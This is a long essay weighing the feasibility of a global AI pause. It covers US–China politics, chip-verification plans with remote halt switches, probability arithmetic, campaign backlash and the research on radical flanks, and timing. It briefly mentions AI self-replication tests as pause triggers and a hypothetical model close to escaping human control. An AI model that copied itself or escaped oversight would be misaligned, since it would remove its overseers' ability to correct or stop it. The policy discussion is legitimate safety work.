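President Trump has refused to slow down AI development because he was worried that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". After meeting technology executives at the White House in September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

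This position is not popular. In the Associated Press poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. But his opponents have gained little from it. 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. A politician who proposed a pause would anger a rich industry and be accused of opposing innovation, without knowing how many votes the proposal would win.

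Yet *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending a plan for a US–China agreement, notes that the same government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, out of concern that people could use it for hacking and terrorism. The government allowed Anthropic to release the model again after the company promised extra safeguards. A temporary ban on one product is a much smaller step than halting frontier development, but it is some evidence that an administration can dislike the idea of a slowdown and still act quickly against a danger it can describe. That makes a conditional pause look more achievable than an immediate one.

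Trump's stated objection also leaves room for a pause that includes China. If he is mainly afraid of losing a lead to China, that fear applies fully to a unilateral pause but much less to one that China joined and American inspectors could check. He may have other reasons that he mentions less often, in which case an offer from Beijing would not move him. Nobody outside the White House can be sure until Beijing makes such an offer.

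### Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements each issued after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", but the statements otherwise nearly match. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a next meeting in or by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

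Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Neither the September statements nor Bessent's plans limit what either country may build. A pause agreement would need channels like these, but governments also set them up with rivals they intend to keep racing.

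There is less evidence about what people in China think. In a 2023 survey of 566 researchers there, 247 of whom worked on AI, only 27% supported a pause of at least six months, though over 90% wanted a mandatory framework for the ethics, safety and governance of large models. Some opponents said they wanted the benefits of large models or thought people overstated the models' influence. Others thought a pause was unrealistic or that six months would change nothing. A longer pause with real enforcement might partly answer those two objections. The survey is old, though, and did not measure the views of the Communist Party's leaders, who would make the decision.

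If Washington and Beijing did agree to a pause, they would not need every other government to join immediately. Other countries are years behind in AI, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. The two powers could threaten holdouts with trade embargoes or offer them a share in running whatever development the agreement allowed. These measures would work less well as chips and knowledge spread.

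### Checking that nobody cheats

Plan A is a proposal published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop. It would have the United States and China regulate AI together under a deal that neither could break, so that neither would have to trust the other. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how it would work:

1. Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
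2. Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
3. Data centres that house the chips also register, and inspectors check that they are very secure against cyberattack.
4. Any data centre that trains AI publishes basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and has to be able to prove that it is running the code it claims to run.
5. Eventually, the chips carry cryptographic software that lets either country halt their work at any time.

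The plan concentrates on chips because they are expensive and come from few factories. An H100, a chip made for AI, costs about $40,000. Someone trying to cheat could link many ordinary devices instead, but Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which even the Chinese government could hardly arrange in secret. The largest successful training run spread across different places has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

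That protection weakens as consumer devices improve. Under Plan A, governments might have to cap the world's production of consumer computing power or redesign the chips once that production doubles. At current growth rates this would happen in the mid-2030s, or earlier if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Better algorithms are another problem, since they let a developer do more with the same chips. One sceptic of pauses guessed that even a strictly enforced limit on computation would slow AI progress only by a factor of two to four.

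The essay compares the scheme to American rules on drugs such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies also register and submit to inspection. This is a good answer to people who fear that chip regulation would need a police state, and it makes the first three steps look quite ordinary. The comparison is less helpful for the last step, because no drug company has to give a rival country a switch that turns off its factories. That step would also come only "eventually", so the agreement would have to survive for some time on inspections alone.

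Plan A would also create opponents, because after 2030 the two governments would no longer allow big companies to train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Still, it gives people who say that verification is impossible a specific plan to criticise. The DeepMind researcher's doubt about competence is harder to answer on paper, because it concerns how well officials would carry out such a plan.

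### Combining the conditions

Putting rough numbers on these conditions shows which matter most. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance the US becomes willing to sign, a 40% chance China then agrees, and a 50% chance the resulting pause covers enough and works well enough to be good. The chance of a good global pause is then 10% × 40% × 50% = 2%.

The second number should be the chance that Beijing would agree if Washington had changed its mind, because the Chinese leadership would then be considering a real offer. It is easy to base the estimate instead on how Beijing behaves today, while Washington refuses to slow down. Someone who did that might put the chance at 10%, which would cut the total to 0.5%.

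With the original figures, tripling Washington's willingness raises the total from 2% to 6%, while improving the last number from 50% to 80% raises it only to 3.2%. Better verification might add more than that, because it could also make both governments more willing to sign. The campaign in the previous section raised the chance of a good pause by half a percentage point. To do the same here by influencing only the American government, it would have to raise Washington's willingness from 10% to 12.5%. One protest is very unlikely to do that, but a campaign that changed a major party's platform might.

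### Two technologies that the public turned against

A 2024 analysis of whether a pause is feasible cites two encouraging cases in which public opposition overcame a large industry. The more dramatic is Germany's rejection of nuclear power. In a study of German media coverage and public opinion around the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, Arlt and Wolling found that opposition to nuclear energy rose from 31% to 73% in about a year. In 2023 Germany finished closing its reactors, which had supplied about a fifth of its electricity. Estimates of the cost range from €18 billion to €250 billion. The closures also left Germany more dependent on Russian energy in the years before Russia invaded Ukraine. So a rich democracy gave up a valuable technology after one vivid accident in another country, and persisted when this became expensive.

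The other case is genetically modified food in Europe. Opposition grew in nearly every EU country during the 1990s, amid a series of unrelated scandals. Mad cow disease infected people, a major French university had an asbestos problem, and inspectors found dioxin in Belgian chicken feed. Europeans concluded that their governments handled biological risks badly, and they became warier of modified crops. By analogy, a campaign for an AI pause might benefit from a scandal about something else that destroys trust in AI companies or their regulators.

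The analysis also argued that the industries were similar in size. It valued a year's output of German nuclear power at about $21 billion and the largest firm in genetically modified seeds at about $47 billion, compared with $80 billion for OpenAI and $196 billion for the whole AI market in 2023. This comparison is much weaker now because investment in AI has since grown enormously.

A bigger difference is that neither halt needed a rival's consent. Germany could close its reactors while France kept its own running, and Europeans could refuse genetically modified food while American farmers grew it. Germany also did not have to worry that reactors abroad would soon design better ones and give another country a military advantage. The two cases are good evidence that public opinion can produce a halt in one country or bloc, but weak evidence about a global pause, and they may even alarm someone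 who fears partial pauses.

The two cases are also a selected sample, because they came from a search for industries that lost to public opposition. Estimating how often such campaigns succeed would require counting the industries that survived them as well.

### The few people who could agree

One writer has asked why coordination should be so hard. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have all said that AI could be a huge danger to humanity, and they are rich, clever and extremely well connected. The writer asked whether the other people they needed would really refuse if these four agreed to stop. The leader of China would also have to join, but the writer did not see why they could not contact him and find something he wanted.

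This is a useful challenge to people who say "arms race" and think no further. In Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's terms, it is an argument that a pause is highly feasible for a handful of people. That doesn't mean those people will try, and several readers gave reasons to doubt it. The heads of the companies may hold power only as long as they keep making progress. If Altman announced that OpenAI was stopping, his investors and staff might look for a new chief executive. Musk has more control over his company, but he still depends on investors who expect growth, and an earlier venture with Altman ended badly.

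AI company leaders may also not want to stop. A leader who expects his company to succeed at alignment sees the race mostly as a contest over who ends up in charge. One reader suggested that such a leader might turn down a guaranteed half share for a 49% chance of winning everything, even with a 2% chance that the world ends.

Needing only a few people to agree does not make agreement likely. If each of five people had an independent 70% chance of saying yes, all five would agree only 17% of the time. In reality, their decisions would affect each other. If each was willing to stop provided the others did, the chance of agreement could be much closer to 70%, and the main obstacle would be finding someone to go first.

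Events in 2026 partly tested the idea that a few leaders could bring about a pause. The Los Angeles Times reported that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Trump refused. The writer had named four executives and the leader of China, but not the American president, who turned out to matter a great deal. This was only a partial test because asking a government to slow everyone down is easier than agreeing with competitors to stop. For a campaigner, the argument mostly affects whom to target. If a few leaders could bring about a pause, changing one of their minds could help more than gaining another million sympathetic voters, but a protest may not be the way to do it.

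### Signs that an estimate is wrong

Estimates like these are little better than guesses, so it helps to decide in advance what would change them. In 2025, the DeepMind researcher said they would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of people at frontier companies had publicly asked for everyone, including their own employer, to stop. A year later, more than 1,000 employees signed the letter about slowing down. Slowing down is a weaker request, so the letter doesn't prove the researcher wrong. But anyone who had similar expectations about what employees would say in public should probably raise their estimate of what else could change.

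Other signs would bear on particular conditions:

| Condition | The estimate was probably too low if | The estimate was probably too high if |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | most voters still favour a pause that binds China after hearing what it would cost | support collapses once pollsters mention the costs |
| US government | Republicans in Congress sponsor a pause bill, or the White House proposes a treaty | Washington responds to a serious AI incident with new security rules and nothing else |
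| China | the dialogue produces an agreed list of conditions for halting | the dialogue meets for years and produces only statements |
| Verification | each country lets the other inspect one of its large data centres | someone trains a near-frontier model on hardware that no government was tracking |

Some signs that a pause can be won deserve much more weight than others. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a determined campaign could win a pause. They think Republicans are 40% likely to sponsor a pause bill if a campaign could win, and 10% likely if it could not. If the bill appears, their estimate should rise from 10% to about 31%, because (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.31. If they think another round of US–China talks is 90% likely if a campaign could win and 80% likely if it could not, news of the talks should raise their estimate only from 10% to about 11%.

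## Estimate the backlash

A campaign for a pause can cause a backlash even if it has little chance of winning one. The worked sum put the damage from backlash at 0.03 points, but that figure was made up. People who give backlash as their reason for staying out usually expect more damage than that, though they disagree about where it would come from. Some expect AI companies to respond badly, some worry about how campaigning affects the people who work on AI safety, and some fear that Congress will become more opposed to AI rules of any kind. Some have also feared violence since April 2026, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

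### Companies that work on their image

In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at an AI laboratory argued against campaigning to the public for a pause, although the option they tentatively favoured was a permanent worldwide halt. This halt would cover chips and algorithms as well as training, perhaps with one closely monitored government project still trying to build safe AI. The researcher set this option aside because they believed almost everyone thought it unrealistic.

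In practice, the researcher wanted a conditional pause, triggered by standard tests of how dangerous a model was. For example, a company might have to stop when its model could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. It could restart once it had good evidence that harm would not follow. Like Karnofsky, the researcher expected this policy to attract much wider support than an immediate halt, partly because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

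The researcher thought that a public campaign would undermine this plan. A campaign creates pressure only if it reaches much of the public, and the researcher guessed that a message for that many people can be only about five words long. That is too short to explain a conditional pause, so the public would demand a flat ban. AI companies would also have a huge new audience that could not tell good safety work from work that merely looks good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to track. Alignment research would suffer badly because it is technical and hard to explain. At the extreme, compliance and public relations departments would replace safety teams. The researcher believed that the best alignment work happened inside the companies, so they opposed public campaigning for this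 reason alone. They still favoured talking to policymakers and people in the industry.

Legislators would face similar pressure. The researcher imagined the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Legislators might regulate that method heavily, and companies might then turn to AI systems that improve themselves, which the researcher thought would be much worse for safety. Environmental campaigns have had comparable results, such as bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power.

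Most of this was a forecast. The researcher reported having seen only that companies already chose their public statements partly based on how people worried about AI risk would react. Leicht, who opposes pausing, offers some evidence on the other side. *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht's March 2026 essay on AI policy, credits competition between companies with producing some response to concerns about child safety and energy use. But hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether its alignment research is any good, whereas parents can often tell when a chatbot has harmed their child.

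What a campaign asks for also matters. A company can fake concern for safety much more easily than a halt to large training runs, which need enormous data centres. The researcher's worry therefore applies more to the years of campaigning, when companies have strong reason to look responsible to avoid a pause, than to a pause that governments have imposed and inspectors can check.

Holly Elmore had argued the opposite in the same debate. She said that outside pressure gives people negotiating inside companies and governments something to bargain with. She thought "Pause AI" was a clear demand that would be hard to misinterpret in a harmful way, and that it put the burden on companies to show their products were safe. She also expected campaigning to raise morale.

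The researcher agreed that public pressure would get more done and called this a huge advantage. They also accepted that outside pressure and inside negotiation had worked together in other movements, but thought this had happened only where the right policy was fairly obvious. They considered Elmore far too optimistic about misinterpretation. They found the existing campaigns "very demoralizing" because campaigners made overconfident claims and used the resulting attention to say the researcher's work wasn't helping.

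The researcher did become more hopeful when campaigners protested against Meta, because earlier protests had targeted the companies that took safety most seriously. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore said that this was her first protest and that it targeted the open release of language models. So part of the harm the researcher feared depended on choices campaigners could change, such as which company to protest against.

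### A movement that puts researchers off

A researcher then at OpenAI worried less about companies than about what campaigning would do to the people who work on AI safety. The researcher described two futures for them. In one, they know more about advanced models than anyone else. They hold hackathons and try out ideas, and talented young researchers join them because they have the best conversations. When the public eventually demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to run it.

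In the other future, they come to resemble the environmental movement. They have a bigger audience but have lost many of the people who understand the technology. They assume anyone who isn't depressed hasn't taken the problem seriously. They obstruct useful alignment research because it might also help companies build stronger models, much as some environmentalists obstruct nuclear power. The laws they win are full of loopholes because they cared more about making a statement than about the details.

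The researcher feared that campaigning for a pause would push the field towards the second future, and cited some early signs of this. Someone had called a friend of theirs who worked in machine learning "worse than Hitler". Some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. In one online exchange, a critic argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might mostly help companies look safe.

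One reader objected that the story works just as well with the good and bad endings swapped. Researchers who avoid politics might make progress too slowly to matter or draw talented people into making AI more capable, while a movement like environmentalism might win national laws and hundreds of billions of dollars. Another reader thought it reasonable not to give money to a company that had helped start the race. The researcher answered that the habit mattered even though the sums were trivial, and asked whether hacker culture could have developed among people who were boycotting computers. A third reader said that people could agree with activists where they were right and disagree where they were wrong.

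Another reader asked the researcher to mention that they worked at OpenAI, and the researcher promptly did. The reader remembered growing much fonder of advertising after joining Google, and more cynical about it again after leaving.

The researcher admitted that both futures were caricatures and was asking people to think about how campaigning affects the field's culture, not to stop campaigning. A few anecdotes can't show that campaigning caused even the behaviour they described. The employees' 2026 letter about slowing down is some evidence against the prediction, because years of protests had apparently not made the idea repellent to technical people. But the request came from colleagues after a frightening hack, and some signatories may dislike the protesters as much as ever.

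### Experiments on radical factions

One of those readers used to expect drastic personal choices and activism to put the public off, but changed their mind after seeing research on climate and animal campaigns. The more extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its radical flank, might make moderates look reasonable by contrast or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics but described the second group the same way to everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group demanded either better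 conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw animal blood over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

Radical tactics made people like the first group less and the moderate group slightly more:

| Average rating | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
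|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group (animal rights) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate group (animal rights) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate group (climate) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group (climate) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, support for the moderates rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which is a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

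Radical demands had a different result, which is more relevant to a group like PauseAI, whose protests are ordinary but whose demand is drastic. In the animal rights experiment, the first group's average support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end the eating of animals altogether. This had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group, although participants identified with the moderates a little more. If AI works the same way, demanding a global pause will make a group much less popular but will neither help nor hurt people who ask for milder rules.

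*The Radical Flank* (2024), by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. The first, with 485 participants, concerned British protests against a university that was cutting its sustainable catering. The second, with 455, concerned an American campaign against fracking. People who saw moderate and radical protesters side by side felt more similar to the moderates and supported them more, but felt less similar to the radicals and supported them less. However, according to Faunalytics' summary, *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*, the moderates' gain in the second experiment was not statistically significant. The summary adds that this experiment described the two groups as having once been united, which may have affected the result. Pause campaigners and AI safety researchers often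 do have a shared past, so the weaker result may be the better guide.

None of these experiments was about AI, and their results may not apply to a pause campaign for several reasons. Participants read about both groups within minutes, which Simpson and colleagues warn may make a contrast between them more likely. Over months, people might forget which group did what, and opponents can try to make them confuse the two. The participants were also members of the public, not senators deciding whether to meet a lobbyist or company executives deciding whether to listen to their safety staff.

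Researchers could test for backlash directly without much difficulty. They could show some voters a pause campaign's material and others something unrelated, then ask all of them about a milder rule, such as compulsory testing by independent experts, and ask again a month later. The polls on pause bills measure how many people like a pause, so they don't show whether hearing about one makes people who dislike it more or less willing to accept milder rules.

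### The attack on Altman's house

Introducing a June 2026 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Zershaaneh Qureshi mentions the petrol bomb attack on Altman's house and gunfire at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Qureshi connects both attacks with AI populism, the view that AI is another way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. So far, people have expressed this view mostly through protests and votes against data centres. Sun expects people to keep acting on their anger until they believe they will share in what AI produces.

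If she is right, much of the anger would exist without any pause campaign, but a campaign could add to the danger. Anyone who tells a very large audience that a few companies may kill everyone has to consider that one listener might decide to carry out an attack alone. The reactions of people who had nothing to do with the attack could then damage the cause. Legislators might avoid meeting campaigners, companies might treat critics as a security problem, and opponents would have a vivid example to cite against every proposal to slow AI down.

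PauseAI condemned the attack. Research on radical factions gives some reason to think this is useful as well as right. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a moderate group may gain support if it separates itself from a radical one, and that opponents may erase the gain if they tie the two together. In their animal rights experiment, moderates gained support even though some of the radicals had advocated violence. PauseAI could benefit in the same way if people see it as the peaceful alternative to the attacker. If they see the attacker as one of its members, PauseAI becomes the radical group, and radical groups lost support in all of these experiments. The experiments are limited evidence here, though, because reading about an invented group that advocates violence is very different from watching news of a real attack.

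### Opponents who close ranks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in a 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that a push for a pause could galvanise its opponents. The 2023 open letter had already provoked opposition even among potential allies. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures but also drew deeply felt criticism from many people who work on AI policy. Those most concerned about harms that AI already causes quarrelled with those most concerned about powerful future systems, and both sides started to treat the dispute as a question of which group people belonged to.

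Leicht describes how the same thing could happen in Congress. The essay responds to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, soon expressed sympathy with their concerns. Campaigners were pleased to have support from both parties, but Leicht thinks ideas that unite the populist left and the populist right rarely pass, because the moderates who can deny a bill 60 votes in the Senate distrust both.

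Moderates then have a reason to attack the idea, not just ignore it. Senators who want some AI regulation also want to reassure voters and donors that they are not against technology or growth, and condemning the pause is an easy way to do that. If enough of them do it, opposing a pause becomes part of being sensible about AI, and a later proposal has to overcome that reputation. Leicht also worries that a fight over the pause during a presidential primary could damage less dramatic policies, including safety reporting, whistleblower protection and independent audits.

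Some campaigners would reply that an extreme demand moves the Overton window, the range of policies people can publicly propose without seeming extreme. Leicht answers that this only works if moderates want a milder version of the same thing. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman instead rejected the bill's whole premise within hours, using phrases like "idiocy" and "China First". Even a moderate who borrowed from the campaign would probably take the popular part about jobs and leave out the warnings about catastrophe. This is a good reason not to apply the experiments directly to Congress, because they included a moderate group with similar aims and Washington may not have one.

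The anonymous researcher from the 2023 debate had a related fear that a famous and controversial issue can leave a government unable to act. Some observers of Congress think it passes bipartisan laws more easily when the public isn't watching. In contrast, 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that intense public concern about the danger is what's missing. It says politicians fear public opinion, and especially fear being blamed for a disaster that people had warned them about.

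Both could be right about different policies. Congress might pass a reporting requirement more easily if few people had heard of it. No government is going to sign a treaty with China to halt a major industry without the public noticing. Someone who thinks only a global pause would be enough may accept some deadlock over small measures to make that pause possible, but someone with more faith in audits should be much more reluctant to.

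Katja Grace rejects much of this caution in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She wants the general public to understand what unchecked AI development could cost them, but many people around her disagree. She thinks some of them see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken", with very unpredictable results, whereas she doesn't believe that involving the public is very dangerous. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident. If AI development did stop, she sees little risk that it would stay stopped for an extremely long time.

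She and Leicht differ most over bad rules. If a clumsy law slows AI everywhere, a campaign that loses control of the details may still do good. Leicht expects the clumsy law to be an American moratorium with no treaty behind it, so that talent, money and chips would move to other countries. Job losses, the environment and dislike of big technology companies all have larger constituencies than catastrophic risk, so Leicht expects safety campaigners to lose whenever the coalition has to choose between their version of the law and another group's. In the sum, the harm from such a law belongs under the bad partial pause, not the backlash.

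### What Washington reacted to in 2026

Senators Warner and Fetterman were probably responding to a bill rather than a protest, since their opposition came so soon after the bill's introduction. "China First" is also an objection to one country stopping alone. The bill included strict export controls on chips to address that objection, but it was still American legislation. Campaigners who want a treaty may therefore have faced a backlash over a proposal they would not have written.

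Leicht was writing about a week after the bill appeared, so the larger claims, that condemning the pause would become a habit and that milder policies would suffer, were predictions. At least one moderate, Senator Elissa Slotkin, had recently made her own AI proposal. Leicht cites it to show that moderates were ignoring Sanders's language, which seems correct, but the proposal also suggests that the pause bill had not made the whole subject too politically risky to take up. By September, leaders of AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown, so whatever damage the bill did in March had not deterred them.

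Trump's refusal to slow down is harder to blame on the campaign, since he also refused when executives asked instead of protesters. If the protesters' unpopularity had been the main problem, rich and well-connected executives should have had more success.

Another theory is that the companies bought the opposition. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who helped build the Tea Party movement and now campaigns on AI risk, told Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that a lot of money was flowing into the White House from big technology companies, while Trump's own voters supported safeguards. Randan Steinhauser, who works with him, said they often hear Republicans argue that China will build the technology if America doesn't. Money and sincere fear of China can easily produce the same opposition. The Steinhausers know Republican politics well, but they are campaigners explaining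 why the other side disagrees, and their account doesn't show that the money changed anyone's position.

The incidents of 2026 seem to have produced more concern than opposition. The employees' letter followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the administration temporarily banned one Anthropic model because it feared what people might do with it.

It is harder to say whether ordinary voters have polarised. In the September poll by the Associated Press, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast, but majorities of both thought so. Pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after a campaign to learn whether it had widened the gap, and even then the results would also reflect the hack, fears of job losses and Trump's own remarks.

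Without such data, people tend to assume that the public shares their own dislikes. Astral Codex Ten's *Real Americans On AI*, a satirical post from December 2026, observes that every faction in the AI debate says real Americans hate the other factions, or will once they notice them. Real Americans supposedly hate PauseAI, for example, for handing the future to China. The post also says that ten years earlier most Americans thought it was silly to worry about AI at all. An estimate of the backlash based on the public's mood then would have been badly out of date by 2026.

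Campaigners have changed too. Elmore told The Inside View that people used to avoid the subject with politicians for fear of seeming crazy and losing whatever influence they had. She began campaigning once she thought the Overton window had moved. In 2026, she told Shapira, in *holly elmore exposes ai doom enablers*, that she had moved from San Francisco to Washington because PauseAI US was now focused less on protests outside AI companies and more on helping constituents talk to their representatives. A meeting between a voter and a member of Congress is unlikely to provoke the reactions the 2023 critics had in mind, so their criticisms need to be checked against what the group does now.

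### Putting a number on it

Some of what people call backlash would be a reaction to a pause itself rather than to the campaign for one. *ai pause the case for asap* discusses the worry that governments might stop AI and damage the economy, and that the public would turn against AI safety in general when no disaster came. The essay describes this worry as questionable. Anyone who shares it should lower their estimate of the value of a good pause, since the harm would only arise if the campaign succeeded.

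To estimate the rest, it helps to name a particular policy that the campaign might damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requiring independent safety tests would add 2 percentage points to the chance that things go well, and that it has a 30% chance of passing Congress. The pause campaign has a 20% chance of making the subject politically toxic, which would cut the law's chance of passing to 20%, and a 10% chance of making the law look moderate, which would raise it to 40%. Otherwise nothing changes. On average, the law's chance of passing falls by one percentage point (0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), so the backlash lowers the chance that things go well by 1% × 2 = 0.02 percentage points.

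If the campaign is instead 10% likely to hurt the law and 20% likely to help it, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.02. Replacing the 0.03 loss in the first worked example with this gain would change the total from −0.02 to +0.03. The experiments are not precise enough to rule out either estimate.

A campaigner should also leave out any damage that would happen without the campaign. Senators can condemn the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill even if no one else joins a march. If the bill alone accounts for half of that 20% risk, the campaign adds only the other 10%, which cancels the 10% chance that the campaign helps.

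## Now or later: choosing the time to ask

People who expect a pause campaign to do more harm than good this year may still want one in a few years. Victoria Krakovna took roughly this position in the 2025 discussion. That discussion began after Buteau and Bagiński's *Safety researchers should take a public stance* urged people at AI companies who privately preferred a ban to say so. Krakovna works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. She signed that letter but two years later thought it "a bit premature".

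### Why some supporters want to wait

Krakovna expected researchers to have more solid evidence of misalignment within a few years. She also thought any pause would probably be finite, and that people would make better use of it once AI systems could do some of the alignment research. In her view, asking too early risked crying wolf and using up political will. She held these views tentatively, writing that a later pause was "quite plausibly" better and that a conditional one seemed much easier to get.

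Shulman, who worried about a leading country wasting its slack, has given similar reasons for not signing the 2023 letter. He expected that any willingness to pause would achieve much more later. Even if an early pause did some good, he would have put it far down his list of requests to policymakers, because it would take a lot of political effort for what it would achieve. He preferred rules like those in the US executive order of the time, which made companies report on the training of powerful new models. Such rules would let officials see what was happening and step in later, without much loss of progress. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

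One reader who agreed with him pointed to the speed of research. If AI systems one day make AI research ten times faster, a six-month pause then would hold back five years' worth of progress at today's speed, while the same pause now would hold back six months' worth. But a late start would also matter more then. If negotiations overran by three months, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen in the meantime.

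Much of this depends on a pause being short. Another commenter observed that people who expect a pause to last only a few months usually mean a unilateral one, where the leader can stop only until its rivals catch up. The commenter didn't know anyone who thought an international pause was feasible but had to be that brief. So anyone who supports a global pause but wants to save it for the best moment has to explain why it would have to be short.

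### The date of the pause and the date of the campaign

Of Krakovna's reasons for waiting, better evidence and more capable AI assistants support starting the pause later, while the fear of crying wolf supports starting the campaign later. You can accept the reasons for delaying the pause and still reject the one for delaying the campaign. Davidson came close to this position when he said he would have a pause begin in two years but supported efforts to get closer to one now.

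The gap between the two dates could be long. A reader of Katja Grace's 2026 essay on pausing as soon as possible listed what would probably have to happen first. With invented durations added, the list looks like this:

1. Campaigners win over enough policymakers and voters (one year).
2. Experts work out the details, such as how to track chips (one year).
3. Governments negotiate and fail (one year).
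4. They negotiate again and agree (one year).
5. The agreement takes effect after a delay, which the reader put at two years.

On this schedule, anyone who wants the pause to begin in 2032 should start campaigning in 2026. Some of the steps could overlap, and a frightened government could skip most of them. Another reader thought Washington could get 80% of the way to a proper pause just by telling the big American companies to stop and settling the details later. The temporary ban on Claude Fable gives this some support. But a halt ordered by Washington would be unilateral until China joined, so this faster route wouldn't help someone who fears unilateral pauses.

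Elmore told the reader who had cited Shulman that getting a pause at any time requires starting to ask now. She said there was no reliable way to time a demand and that a pause would become more popular as people became familiar with it. The delays make her first point persuasive. But people can start asking now for a pause that begins in 2029 or when a stated danger appears, so her argument doesn't settle what they should ask for.

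There is also a case for campaigning late. One commenter imagined a company demonstrating that its model was badly misaligned and one step from permanently escaping human control, while government testers and independent researchers confirmed the finding. The head of Anthropic would ask Congress to make every company pause, with a draft policy ready, and would address the United Nations a week later. The commenter hoped the resulting political will would produce sensible laws instead of random anti-AI ones. It might, but before the emergency somebody would have to write the policy, win the testers' trust and persuade the executive to speak. Few people outside the companies and governments could contribute much in that final week.

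In her essay, Grace argued against waiting for the last safe moment. She said that nobody can stop AI development at the precise second they decide to, that people can't tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that by the time they are confident it will be very late to begin. One reader added that researchers would have to understand the current model far better than they understand any model today to know that the next one would be fatal. These are good arguments against waiting until the last moment, but they don't show that this is the right year. Another reader complained that Grace never said what "pause now" would concretely mean.

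### Whether a pause can happen only once

Some people who want to wait also believe society will get only one chance to pause. Grace thought it at least as likely that one pause would make another easier. A major reason people don't support a pause is that they think it is impossible, so doing it once would show them that it can be done and leave the machinery in place for next time. She also expected the public, which feels powerless over AI, to become more active after seeing institutions control it.

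Her readers argued about whether the covid pandemic supports her. The first doubted that countries were better prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, because the measures had become so divisive and their opponents had had time to organise. Someone replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while hardly anyone would notice a halt to AI research. Another cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced vaccines quickly, as something to copy next time. The first reader accepted that science had gained even if public attitudes had worsened, but said this was a personal impression, not based on data. This reader concluded that a first attempt helps a second if people agree afterwards that it worked. Another reader put the chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely at about 50%.

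Someone can be unsure about this and still prefer an early pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause next year would add 5 percentage points to the chance that things go well, and that a pause at a more dangerous time would add 20. Without the early pause, the later one has a 30% chance of happening.

| Early pause | Chance of the later pause | Total value in points |
|---|---|---|
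| None | 30% | 6 |
| Makes the later one more likely | 40% | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| Halves the later one's chance | 15% | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Rules the later one out | 0% | 5 |

The early pause is worse than no pause only if it nearly rules out the later one. This would no longer hold if the early pause did harm in itself, as Shulman feared a unilateral pause would.

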